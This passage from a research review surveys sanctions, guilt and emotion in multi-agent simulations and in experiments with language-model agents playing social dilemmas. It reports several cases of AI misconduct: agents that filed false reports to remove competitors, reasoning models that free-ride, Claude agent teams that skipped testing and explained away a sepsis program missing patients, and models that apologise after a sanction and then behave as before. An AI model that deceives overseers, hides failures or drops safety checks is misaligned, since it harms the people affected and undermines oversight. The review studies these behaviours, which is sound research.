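Harsh fines have a cost when learners make mistakes. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) let a planner search for the best schedule of fines for four learning agents on a commons, to see when it would choose graduated sanctions, which are small for small offences and rise steeply for large ones. The political economist Elinor Ostrom had found such sanctions in many communities that managed shared resources well. When the fines were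 lost to the group, the planner chose graduated ones, but only if the agents applied what they had learned about one amount to similar amounts. When the group got the money back, the planner chose near-maximum fines for any offence, because these deterred overuse at no cost to the group as a whole. When the agents instead voted for representatives with their own proposals, they largely solved the commons problem but fined each other too much.

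These models assume a regulator that sees everyone's consumption, collects every fine and wants the group to do well. In practice, the regulator may have to rely on agents to report each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that badly behaved language-model agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Enforcement was more robust when it took each reporter's record into account and gave false reports increasing weight. The regulator can also abuse its position. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption using a game in which a leader can fine the other members but cannot be fined.

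It may be better to make defection impossible than to punish it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. This approach suits trades better than joint projects, because a third party can hold both goods until the exchange is complete.

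### Language models that choose whether to have sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would join a group with sanctions and pay to enforce cooperation there. They adapted an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6.

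In the group with sanctions, members could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. If all seven agents were in this group, an agent would gain 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything. The other six could more than cancel that gain by each spending one token on punishment, which would take away 18 in total, but each would rather the others did the spending.

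The agents could not talk, but they could see what everyone had done in recent rounds, under labels that changed each round. The prompts gave the rules but no goal. The table shows averages, and free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding | Earned per round |
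|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (2006)** | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
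| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than any of the ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over time:

- The four ordinary models became more cooperative.
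- o1-mini became less cooperative, left the group with sanctions and ended up contributing nothing.
- o3-mini at low and medium reasoning kept contributing about the same moderate amount, whatever happened.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperation and defection.

The models' explanations fit these patterns. o1-mini wrote that without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama wrote that contributing would increase the project's earnings, and therefore its own, and might influence how others used rewards and punishments. The contrast largely remained when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and the wording for these two models.

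The evidence is weaker for some reasoning models than for others, since the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run. All of these models are several generations old. Li and Shirado found the same tendency in reasoning models, as a later section describes.

Contributions alone are a misleading measure of how well a group did. GPT-4o contributed 5 tokens less than Llama but earned the most, and o3-mini at high reasoning earned less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains this, because each token spent on it destroys 4 in total, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence, and whether cooperation based on rewards would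 last. It might break down if an agent joined that was content to free-ride without being rewarded.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Enforcement can also fail among agents that have no conflict of interest. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each version about 30 times.

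In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

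With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. How safely a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

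Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in emergencies because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, and more often treated it as somebody else's job or explained it away. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 higher once the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, discovery and fixing. The same behaviour appeared in the news task, but it explained less of the gap there.

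The remedies that worked gave the job to somebody in particular:

- **A safety lead.** The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, though unevenly across models.
- **A safety specification.** The manager wrote down the safety requirements and shared them with everyone before dividing up the work. This added 15 points. It did not lead to more testing, and seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious.
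- **Both together.** This added 32 points and was the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models but was unreliable overall. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. This norm, which applied to everyone, did less than giving one agent the duty and the power to act. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead similarly brought teams running on Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

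The outcome resembles the second-order dilemma in Axelrod's game, where everyone benefits from enforcement and no one in particular has to provide it. But the agents did not face a social dilemma, because they had no payoffs of their own and none profited from leaving the checks to others. A lower safety score also brought a better business score, so the teams made a different trade-off from the same model working alone, rather than simply doing worse work. The results may not carry over to other developers' models.

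### Following a norm and fearing a fine

Anagnou and Salge object that in most experiments on norms among language models, the researchers tell the agents how to earn points, and often to earn as many as possible, so the outcome largely follows from the payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, but they explained the payoffs and told the models that they were in a public goods game, which a model will probably recognise from its training data. Such experiments can show that language models are able to sustain a norm, but not what the models would treat as important in real use, where a purchasing agent might have instructions to "get a good deal" while also trying to help the supplier's agent, with no points for either.

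The objection clearly applies to the players in the norm-enhanced Markov game, which learned only from consumption and fines. It applies less to *Corrupted by Reasoning*. All the models in that study faced the same payoffs, yet their average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens, so most of that variation must come from the models themselves. Anagnou and Salge would attribute it to what they call emulated stakes, which are tendencies picked up in training to act as if something mattered.

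In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents sharing a resource get no description of the payoffs. They have to infer the consequences of their actions from experience, and they propose norms and vote on them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, the teams have to weigh conflicting goals without any points to earn.

If agents stop following a norm when sanctions are removed, the sanctions were maintaining it. Anagnou and Salge would still call the behaviour a norm, since their definition concerns the group and not its members' motives. But a designer who wants to know whether an agent can be trusted without supervision will conclude that it was only avoiding the penalty. *Corrupted by Reasoning* can't show whether this is true of its models, because the agents chose their own groups, and those that went without sanctions may have already been planning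 to free-ride. Assigning agents to groups at random would avoid this problem.

If the behaviour continues, the agent may have internalised the norm, or it may have learned the habit in training. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which a language model read wrong answers from several other participants before giving its own. The model often abandoned a correct answer to agree with them, although they were only lines of text and could not reward or punish it.

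Axelrod's game suggests a finer test, which is to vary the chance of being seen. Suppose that defection brings 3 points and a single observer would impose a penalty of 9. An agent that only fears the penalty will defect whenever the chance of being seen is below one in three, while an agent that follows the norm will cooperate even when it is certain that nobody is watching. If the penalty is only 2 points, an agent that cares only about its payoff will defect even when it is certain to be seen, because it still gains a point.

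An agent with a moral term in its objective falls between these two, because it cooperates when unobserved unless the gain from defecting is large enough. A designer could measure how strongly such an agent holds to a norm by increasing that gain until the agent defects.

Testing whether a language model follows a norm requires measuring its actions. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then behave as before. If a harsher penalty changes only the apology, the model is not following the norm and the penalty is not deterring it.

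## Emotions as decision rules and as signals

Frank argues that emotions such as anger and guilt benefit people by making them act against their immediate interest. In *Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise*, Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell (1997) asked whether artificial agents with similar emotions earn more in the long run. They took the idea from Matt Ridley, who argues in *The Origins of Virtue* that moral sentiments stop people from being "rational fools" who make a quick gain but lose everyone's trust.

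Their simulation had three groups of four agents: one of altruists, one of egoists, and one with two of each. The program repeatedly paired agents at random, from the same group or different ones, for a round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent gave up 1 point to play, and an agent that ran too low on points missed a turn.

The egoists always defected. The altruists played tit-for-tat with outsiders but cooperated with members of their own group, even those that had defected against them. The only exception was that a poor altruist defected against a wealthy member of its group. If the wealthy member was also an altruist, it cooperated anyway so that the poor one could catch up.

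Over 50 repetitions, the group of egoists started well and then stopped gaining, because altruists in the other groups had begun to retaliate and the 1 point from mutual defection only covers the fee. The all-altruist group earned the most in the long run. In the mixed group, however, the egoists earned more than the altruists, who kept cooperating with them. Bordini, Bazzan and colleagues later reported in *Moral Sentiments in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Multi-Agent Systems* (2000) that generous agents helped their group without giving up too much themselves.

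These results count against always defecting, but not against maximising payoff. After the fee, an egoist gets 4 points from its first meeting with a tit-for-tat player and nothing from later ones, whereas a player that always cooperates gets 2 points each time. From the third meeting on, the cooperator has earned more in total, so a far-sighted payoff maximiser would cooperate with outsiders. It would still have good reason to exploit the altruists in its own group, and would probably have earned more than any agent in the simulation.

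The comparison also lacks a group of plain tit-for-tat players, which would have cooperated with each other as reliably as the altruists did. In an all-altruist group, the altruists' extra generosity mainly provided a kind of insurance. When a wealthy altruist lets a poor one exploit it, the poor one gets 5 points instead of 3, but the pair's total falls from 6 to 5.

### Anger and gratitude as counters

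In *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon modelled two emotions in a game where two agents stand back to back on a grid. Each agent can see only half of the grid, so they ask each other where objects are. Telling the truth counts as cooperation and lying as defection. A mediator then tells each agent whether the other's answer was true.

Every lie an agent receives adds to its anger, and every true answer adds to its gratitude. A cooperating agent starts to defect when its anger reaches a threshold, which the designer sets at one, two or three lies. A defecting agent returns to cooperation after one, two or three true answers. The two thresholds give nine possible "characters". Agents of all nine characters decide without considering past or future points.

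The quickest-reacting character, with both thresholds at one, behaves exactly like tit-for-tat if it starts by cooperating. In five games of 200 rounds against a random player, both scored 462, 466, 448, 445 and 424.

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues then ran all nine characters against six fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, the random player, an agent that always lies, one that always tells the truth, and two that try to exploit their partners, "Joss" and "Tester". Joss plays tit-for-tat but has a one-in-ten chance of defecting in any round. Tester opens with a defection and continues to defect now and then if its partner doesn't retaliate. The table covers the characters that return to cooperation after a single true answer. The agent's own totals are calculated from the published scores.

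| Lies needed to make the agent defect | Own score against random | Own score against tester | Own score against joss | Own total, all six opponents | Total for both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as tit-for-tat) | 449 | 533 | 228 | 2,609 | 5,231 |
| 2 | 398 | 465 | 417 | 2,678 | 5,775 |
| 3 | 372 | 443 | 449 | 2,662 | 5,896 |

The most tolerant character produced the highest combined score for the two players, but it earned less itself against the random player, which it could not make more cooperative. Each time it cooperates with the random player instead of defecting, it loses 1.5 points on average and the random player gains 3.5.

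Against joss, however, tolerance nearly doubled the agent's own score, because an agent that retaliates at once gets caught in the same cycle of mutual punishment that two tit-for-tat players enter after a mistake. Over all six opponents, the tolerant characters therefore earned slightly more than tit-for-tat, although most of the benefit went to their partners. The tolerant characters would have earned less if more of the opponents had been random players and testers.

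Forgiving slowly had no such advantage. When the most tolerant character needed three true answers instead of one before it cooperated again, the two players' combined total fell from 5,896 to 5,236.

If an emotional agent can be identical to tit-for-tat, it is unclear what the emotion contributes. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues contrast their agent with "rational" players that respond to payoffs, but tit-for-tat doesn't calculate payoffs either. The tolerant character can be described without mentioning anger, as a version of tit-for-tat that waits for three defections. In this game, then, an emotion is a name for a counter. The counter takes little computation, needs only the information that the partner lied, and lets a designer adjust punishment and forgiveness separately. An emotional state is more than a record of the partner's moves when it carries over to another partner or responds to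 the agent's own behaviour.

### Moods that carry over to new partners

People's emotions carry over from one partner to the next. In the ultimatum game, people often reject small offers, although this leaves them with nothing. Straub and Murnighan found that people did so even when they didn't know how much money the proposer had to divide, so the offer couldn't have looked unfair compared with the proposer's share. In experiments by Pillutla and colleagues, people who had spitefully rejected a small offer were more likely to act spitefully towards their next partner. Direct reciprocity can't explain this, because the new partner had done nothing to them.

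Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023), in *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agents both stable social preferences and a changing mood. Some agents were altruistic and cared only about others' scores, some were selfish and cared only about their own, and some cared about both. An agent's mood improved after good results and worsened after bad ones, and it determined how likely the agent was to set its preference aside for a while. In a bad mood, the agent tried to get as far ahead of its partner as possible, and in a good mood it tried to make their scores as equal as possible.

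The agents played a game called Colored Trails. Two agents start with four coloured chips each on a board of 16 coloured tiles, and an agent can step onto a tile only by using a chip of the same colour. One agent proposes a swap of chips, which the other accepts or refuses. An agent scores 1 point for each unused chip and 1.5 for each step, or 3 for each step if it reaches the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in three steps with one chip left scores 10, while an agent that gets stuck after two steps with two left scores 5. Refusing a swap can therefore greatly reduce both agents' scores.

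In populations with more than one kind of preference, agents with moods ended up with significantly more equal scores than agents with fixed preferences, but a slightly lower total. Moods can even out scores because an altruist that keeps losing becomes less generous, while a selfish agent that keeps winning becomes more generous. The result is partly built in, because agents in a good mood aim directly at equality. One drawback is that an agent in a bad mood may become hostile to a partner that had nothing to do with its losses.

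Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes another design in which the agent responds to its own conduct. The agents had to forage to survive and learned by trial and error. An agent lost reward if it could have helped another without losing or risking much but didn't, a penalty Collins compares to guilt or regret. These agents learned to share resources with less training than ordinary selfish learners.

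Sharing was also in each agent's long-term interest in this environment. The penalty therefore helped agents find a profitable strategy sooner, much as Frank thought guilt helps people resist temptations they would later regret giving in to. The designer still had to specify by hand when an agent should have helped.

### Guilt as a self-imposed cost

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether guilt could survive among agents that copy whoever earns most. They built on a design by Ronald Arkin for military robots, in which a guilt variable rises whenever the robot wrongly uses lethal force, and blocks further lethal action once it reaches a set level. Their own version works in three steps:

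1. The agent keeps a counter of its wrongs, which starts at zero and rises by 1 each time it defects.
2. When the counter reaches the agent's guilt threshold, the agent has to do something about it.
3. The agent gives up γ points, as a costly apology or a self-punishment, and the counter falls by 1. Its partner receives nothing. The agent may also switch from defecting to cooperating.

An agent that loses points for its guilt starts at a disadvantage, because the points come out of its payoff and not just its utility.

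A simple example has three types of agent playing ten rounds of a game in which cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 2. A remorseful agent defects in the first round, gives up γ, and cooperates from then on. An unreformed agent gives up γ in every round but goes on defecting. An unemotional defector always defects and never gives up γ.

Pereira and colleagues compared two versions of guilt. In one, an agent's guilt rises whenever it defects. In the other, guilt rises only if the partner has cooperated or has shown guilt for its own defection. The table shows the points an agent earns over the ten rounds.

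| Agent | Partner | Guilt whatever the partner does | Guilt that depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remorseful** | Remorseful | 9 − γ | 9 − γ |
| **Remorseful** | Unemotional defector | −9 − γ | 0 |
| **Unemotional defector** | Remorseful | 18 | 0 |
| **Unreformed** | Remorseful | 18 − 10γ | 18 − 10γ |

In the first version, a remorseful agent that meets an unemotional defector loses γ points to guilt over its own defection, then cooperates for nine rounds while the defector exploits it. The defector earns 18 points, twice the 9 that remorseful agents would earn from each other if γ were zero, so defectors take over at any value of γ. In the second version, the remorseful agent feels no guilt towards such a partner and keeps defecting, so neither gains anything. Remorseful agents still earn 9 − γ from each other, so they do better than defectors as long as γ is below 9.

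The guilt penalty γ, which is the number of points an agent gives up after each defection, also has to be large enough. Otherwise an unreformed agent can accept the penalty, which gets others to cooperate, and carry on defecting. If γ is 0.5, this agent earns 13 points against a remorseful partner, while two remorseful agents earn only 8.5 each. If γ is 2, it loses 2 points overall and they earn 7 each. The break-even point is a γ of 1, which is also the number of points an agent gives up by cooperating for one round. Above that, an agent does better by reforming than by continuing to defect and accept the penalty. The penalty thus serves the purpose that Frank gave to blushing, as a signal that cheats can't profitably copy.

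In populations of 100 agents, however, remorseful agents were the most common type only when γ was between about 1 and 1.5. This is probably because they compete with unconditional cooperators, which earn 10 points from each other and never have to give any up. In an evenly split population, unconditional cooperators overtake remorseful agents once γ exceeds 1. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional cooperators, as in Danielson's populations of conditional and unconditional cooperators. When cooperating gave the partner 4 points instead of 2, the range widened to about 1 to 5.

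A higher guilt threshold narrows the range of γ. With a threshold of 3, an agent defects for four rounds before its guilt takes effect, so it has fewer rounds left to benefit from cooperation. The upper limit on γ falls from 9 to 6.

This competition does not include tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players would earn 10 points each, without an opening defection or a payment, and either would lose only 1 point to a constant defector. The model shows how guilt can persist against defection, but not that it is better than reciprocity. It also helps explain why a language model's apology has so little value, since the language model gives up nothing by apologising.

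### Guilt on networks

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models the effort of finding out whether a partner shows guilt as a reduction in an agent's payoff. Agents that make this effort compete with agents whose guilt ignores the partner and so reduces their payoff by less.

In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, this produces a cycle. Agents that don't check their partners avoid losing points on checking, so they displace those that do. Unemotional defectors then exploit them and take over. Agents that check can displace the defectors and restart the cycle if checking takes few enough points, which means less than about 0.73 with the payoffs above and a γ of 1. Guilt felt regardless of the partner never became common in these populations.

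Cimpeanu and colleagues then placed 900 agents on a grid where each met only its four neighbours. When checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly or not at all, guilt that depended on the partner dominated for values of γ from about 1 to 8, a much wider range than in the well-mixed population. Agents copied their neighbours, so similar agents formed clusters. Remorseful agents inside a cluster mostly met others like themselves, so defectors could exploit only those at the edge.

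They also used networks of 1,000 agents in which a few agents had very many connections and most had few, as in many real networks. When cooperating gave the partner 4 points, even guilt that involved no check on the partner survived and became common, because the agent's neighbours protected it.

The networks themselves account for some of the cooperation, because clusters also protect cooperators that have no emotions, as in Nowak and May's grid. On the grid with the larger benefit, these plain cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs. Guilt made the most difference when the benefit of cooperation was small. Designers may find a simple guilt rule good enough for agents that deal mostly with the same few partners, but such a rule is easy to exploit in an open market.

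### Asking language models how they feel

Language models can write about anger without having an anger counter programmed into them. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the emotions that models report are connected to what they do. They used a game in which an observer can pay to punish unfairness between two other players. The observer gets nothing back and never meets the players again, so a payoff maximiser would not pay.

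In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping between 16 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, which varied from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's share to zero. Before and after deciding, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense its emotion was, each on a scale from −100 to 100.

Liu and colleagues first ran 60 trials with each of 1,017 people. They then created 4,068 language-model agents, 1,017 each from GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's prompt gave the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the people. Newer models have since replaced all four.

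All four models punished more than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal, while the models' punishment jumped at a 16 to 14 division and then stayed high. In every model except GPT-3.5, unpleasant emotion was more closely associated with punishment than it was in people.

To test whether reporting an emotion affected the decision, Liu and colleagues repeated the game without asking for a report. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much asking for a report multiplied the odds of punishment.

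| | Correlation between unpleasant emotion and punishment | Effect of the request on the odds of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.19 | × 2 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.73 | × 2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.62 | × 5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 0.44 | × 11 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.10 | More than × 100 |

Asking about emotion therefore caused more punishment, but it is less clear why. People who solved a small maths problem at the same point in the game did not punish more, so for them the effect came from the question's emotional content, not the interruption. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for the models. A model that has just written that it feels terrible about a division may punish it simply because such a text would normally continue that way.

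The price of punishment also influenced the models' decisions less than people's. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each decision, price accounted for 31% of the prediction for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive. For the two reasoning models, the best predictor was the rating of how pleasant the emotion was, at over 40%, compared with 21% for people.

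An agent that punishes however many points it loses by doing so would solve the second-order dilemma in Axelrod's norms game, where everybody prefers to leave punishment to others, but it can do a lot of damage. Suppose an observer gives up 9 points to punish a division of 16 to 14. The divider loses its 16 points, so 25 of the 40 points in the game disappear because the divider kept one point more than its fair share, and the player who received 14 gets no compensation.

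These results look very different from those of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which every model rewarded others more often than it punished them. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Liu and colleagues' agents could not reward anyone, played a human character, and faced clear unfairness in every trial except those with equal divisions. A designer who wants to know how readily a model punishes would have to test it in the setting where it will be used.

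### Faces in the prisoner's dilemma

An emotion can also influence cooperation when an agent shows it to a partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues tested how language models respond to facial expressions. The models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The instructions described the partner as an anonymous person, but it was a script with a computer-drawn face.

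The researchers varied three things about the partner:

- **Reputation.** Before the game, the model learned that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it.
- **Strategy.** A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionate one exploited the model often and cooperated just enough to encourage it to continue.
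- **Expression.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, with no caption. A partner with cooperative expressions showed joy when both had cooperated and regret when it had exploited the model. One with competitive expressions did the reverse, as if it were sorry to have missed a chance. A third kind always looked neutral.

A smile could be a good or a bad sign depending on the result of the round, so to respond sensibly, a model had to recognise the expression and connect it with that result.

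De Melo and colleagues first tested three older models that answer without extended reasoning, in 702 games each, and then three newer reasoning models, in 180 games each. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in cooperation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are removed. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

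| | Strategy | Reputation | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** (reasoning) | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| **GPT-5.2** (reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The partner's actual behaviour mattered most for every model. The reasoning models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Expressions had a modest effect on the older models. Pooled together, the older models and the people cooperated 55% of the time with partners that showed cooperative expressions and 44% with those that showed competitive ones. Expressions had no overall effect on the reasoning models, and only Gemini 3 Flash showed a statistically significant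 response.

Before each round, the reasoning models also estimated how likely the partner was to cooperate, and the partner's facial expressions still clearly influenced those estimates. But the models gave the expressions less weight when deciding what to do. That was sensible in this experiment, because each set of expressions appeared equally often with both strategies, so the expressions did not help predict what the partner would do next.

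A model that relies on its partner's facial expressions is easier to exploit. When an extortionate partner with a good reputation looked regretful, Gemini 2.0 Flash cited the partner's "likely regret" as one reason to cooperate again. In the same situation, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the regret but defected, and wrote that it would cooperate again if the partner's behaviour changed.

Some of the older models' sensitivity came from misunderstanding the game. De Melo and colleagues also gave the models a game with no dilemma, in which cooperating earned a player more points whatever its partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and still reacted to reputations and faces. The reasoning models cooperated in every round.

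Factors other than reasoning may help explain why the newer models seem less emotional. They also differ from the older models in training and size, and they had to explain every decision, whereas the older models did so only in a separate set of games. The newer models still cooperated almost without exception in the game with no dilemma when the researchers reduced their reasoning to a minimum, so some of the improvement probably came from training. Among six open models, expressions had a significant effect only on Gemma 4, although some of the others may have been poor at reading faces.

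The reasoning models differed more clearly in the last round. They knew when it was coming, so a payoff maximiser would defect. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 defected every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated every time. Gemini 3 Flash was in between, and its partner's facial expressions made a large difference. When it knew nothing about a generous partner's reputation, it cooperated in 8 out of 10 games if the partner had shown cooperative expressions and in 2 out of 10 if the expressions had been competitive. These numbers are rough, with only ten games in each condition, but emotional displays may have the most influence when an agent can no longer rely on the threat of retaliation.

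### Emotional behaviour and feeling

None of these experiments shows that an artificial agent feels anything. This is obvious for simple counters, and Pereira and colleagues explicitly treat emotions as strategies that involve no subjective experience.

Language models are harder to judge because they describe emotions fluently. When one of Liu and colleagues' agents rated its emotion at −70, the number could have come from an internal state that also drove its decision. But the agent had been given a person's characteristics, so it may have been estimating how that person would feel. Or it may have drawn on descriptions of unfairness in its training data.

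Liu and colleagues argue that the effect of asking for a report rules out the last explanation and points to an intermediate emotional state. This doesn't follow, because a model trained on stories in which outraged people punish wrongdoers should also punish more after writing that it was outraged. They acknowledge that the internal processes are unknown and suggest looking for them directly. Researchers could search for a signal inside the model that responds to unfairness before anyone mentions emotion, then strengthen or weaken it and see whether punishment changes. If it did, that would be good evidence of a state that works like anger, though it wouldn't show whether the model feels it.

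A model's explanations are also weak evidence of feeling. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned its partner's regret, but de Melo and colleagues point out that an explanation can be a justification made up afterwards. Displays of emotion are even weaker evidence. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, a script with no emotional state displayed faces that still changed how some of the models played.

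## How language-model agents behave in shared-resource dilemmas

Developers of language models rarely choose among the three designs. They train a model on a large amount of human writing, then train it further to be helpful and to solve problems, and its behaviour in social dilemmas is mostly a by-product of this training. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether it behaves more like a payoff maximiser or an agent following a norm it has learned.

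Both kinds of agent cooperate when cooperation pays, so the most useful experiments change the payoffs and check whether the agents' behaviour changes too.

### Reasoning and free-riding

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave several models a one-round public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, so that keeping the money was the dominant choice. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. The table shows how often models from four companies cooperated in 100 trials each of this game and a prisoner's dilemma.

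| | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

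The reasoning models cooperated less in all four families, but the size of the drop varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without extended reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it used extended reasoning. So reasoning can't fully explain the differences in cooperation, and each company's training probably matters a good deal.

GPT-4o and o1 also differ in ways other than reasoning, so Li and Shirado had GPT-4o itself work through the public goods decision in steps. With 15 steps, it cooperated only 33% of the time. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two models, but GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The extra steps may have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

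Next, groups of four played ten rounds. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less in total. GPT-4o cooperated less after playing with o1, while o1 cooperated somewhat more. In groups with two of each, the overall cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

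Li and Shirado told the models that future interactions were uncertain, but not that there would be ten rounds, so o1 had little basis for working out that cooperation could be worthwhile in a repeated game. The fact that its groups ended up poor therefore doesn't establish that o1 is bad at maximising its payoff. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed their agents the history of recent rounds, and reasoning models still contributed less than ordinary ones.

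### A habit of paying the fair share

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found steady cooperation, then tested whether it depended on the payoffs. The study ran 3,950 collective-risk games, each with six players who started with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, each player gave 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

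An equal split of the target requires 20 units from each player, or 2 a round, and leaves each with 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p), which equals 20 when p is 1/2. At a risk of 10%, each can expect to keep 36, so the players are much better off giving nothing. At 90%, each can expect to keep only 4, so reaching the target is far better. Even at 90%, it is still a Nash equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, as in the smaller game in the first section.

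The five models in the table below came from different companies and are the sort a business might deploy in large numbers. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 100%. The best possible payoff, averaged over those levels, was 25.5 units per player.

| | Units given at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
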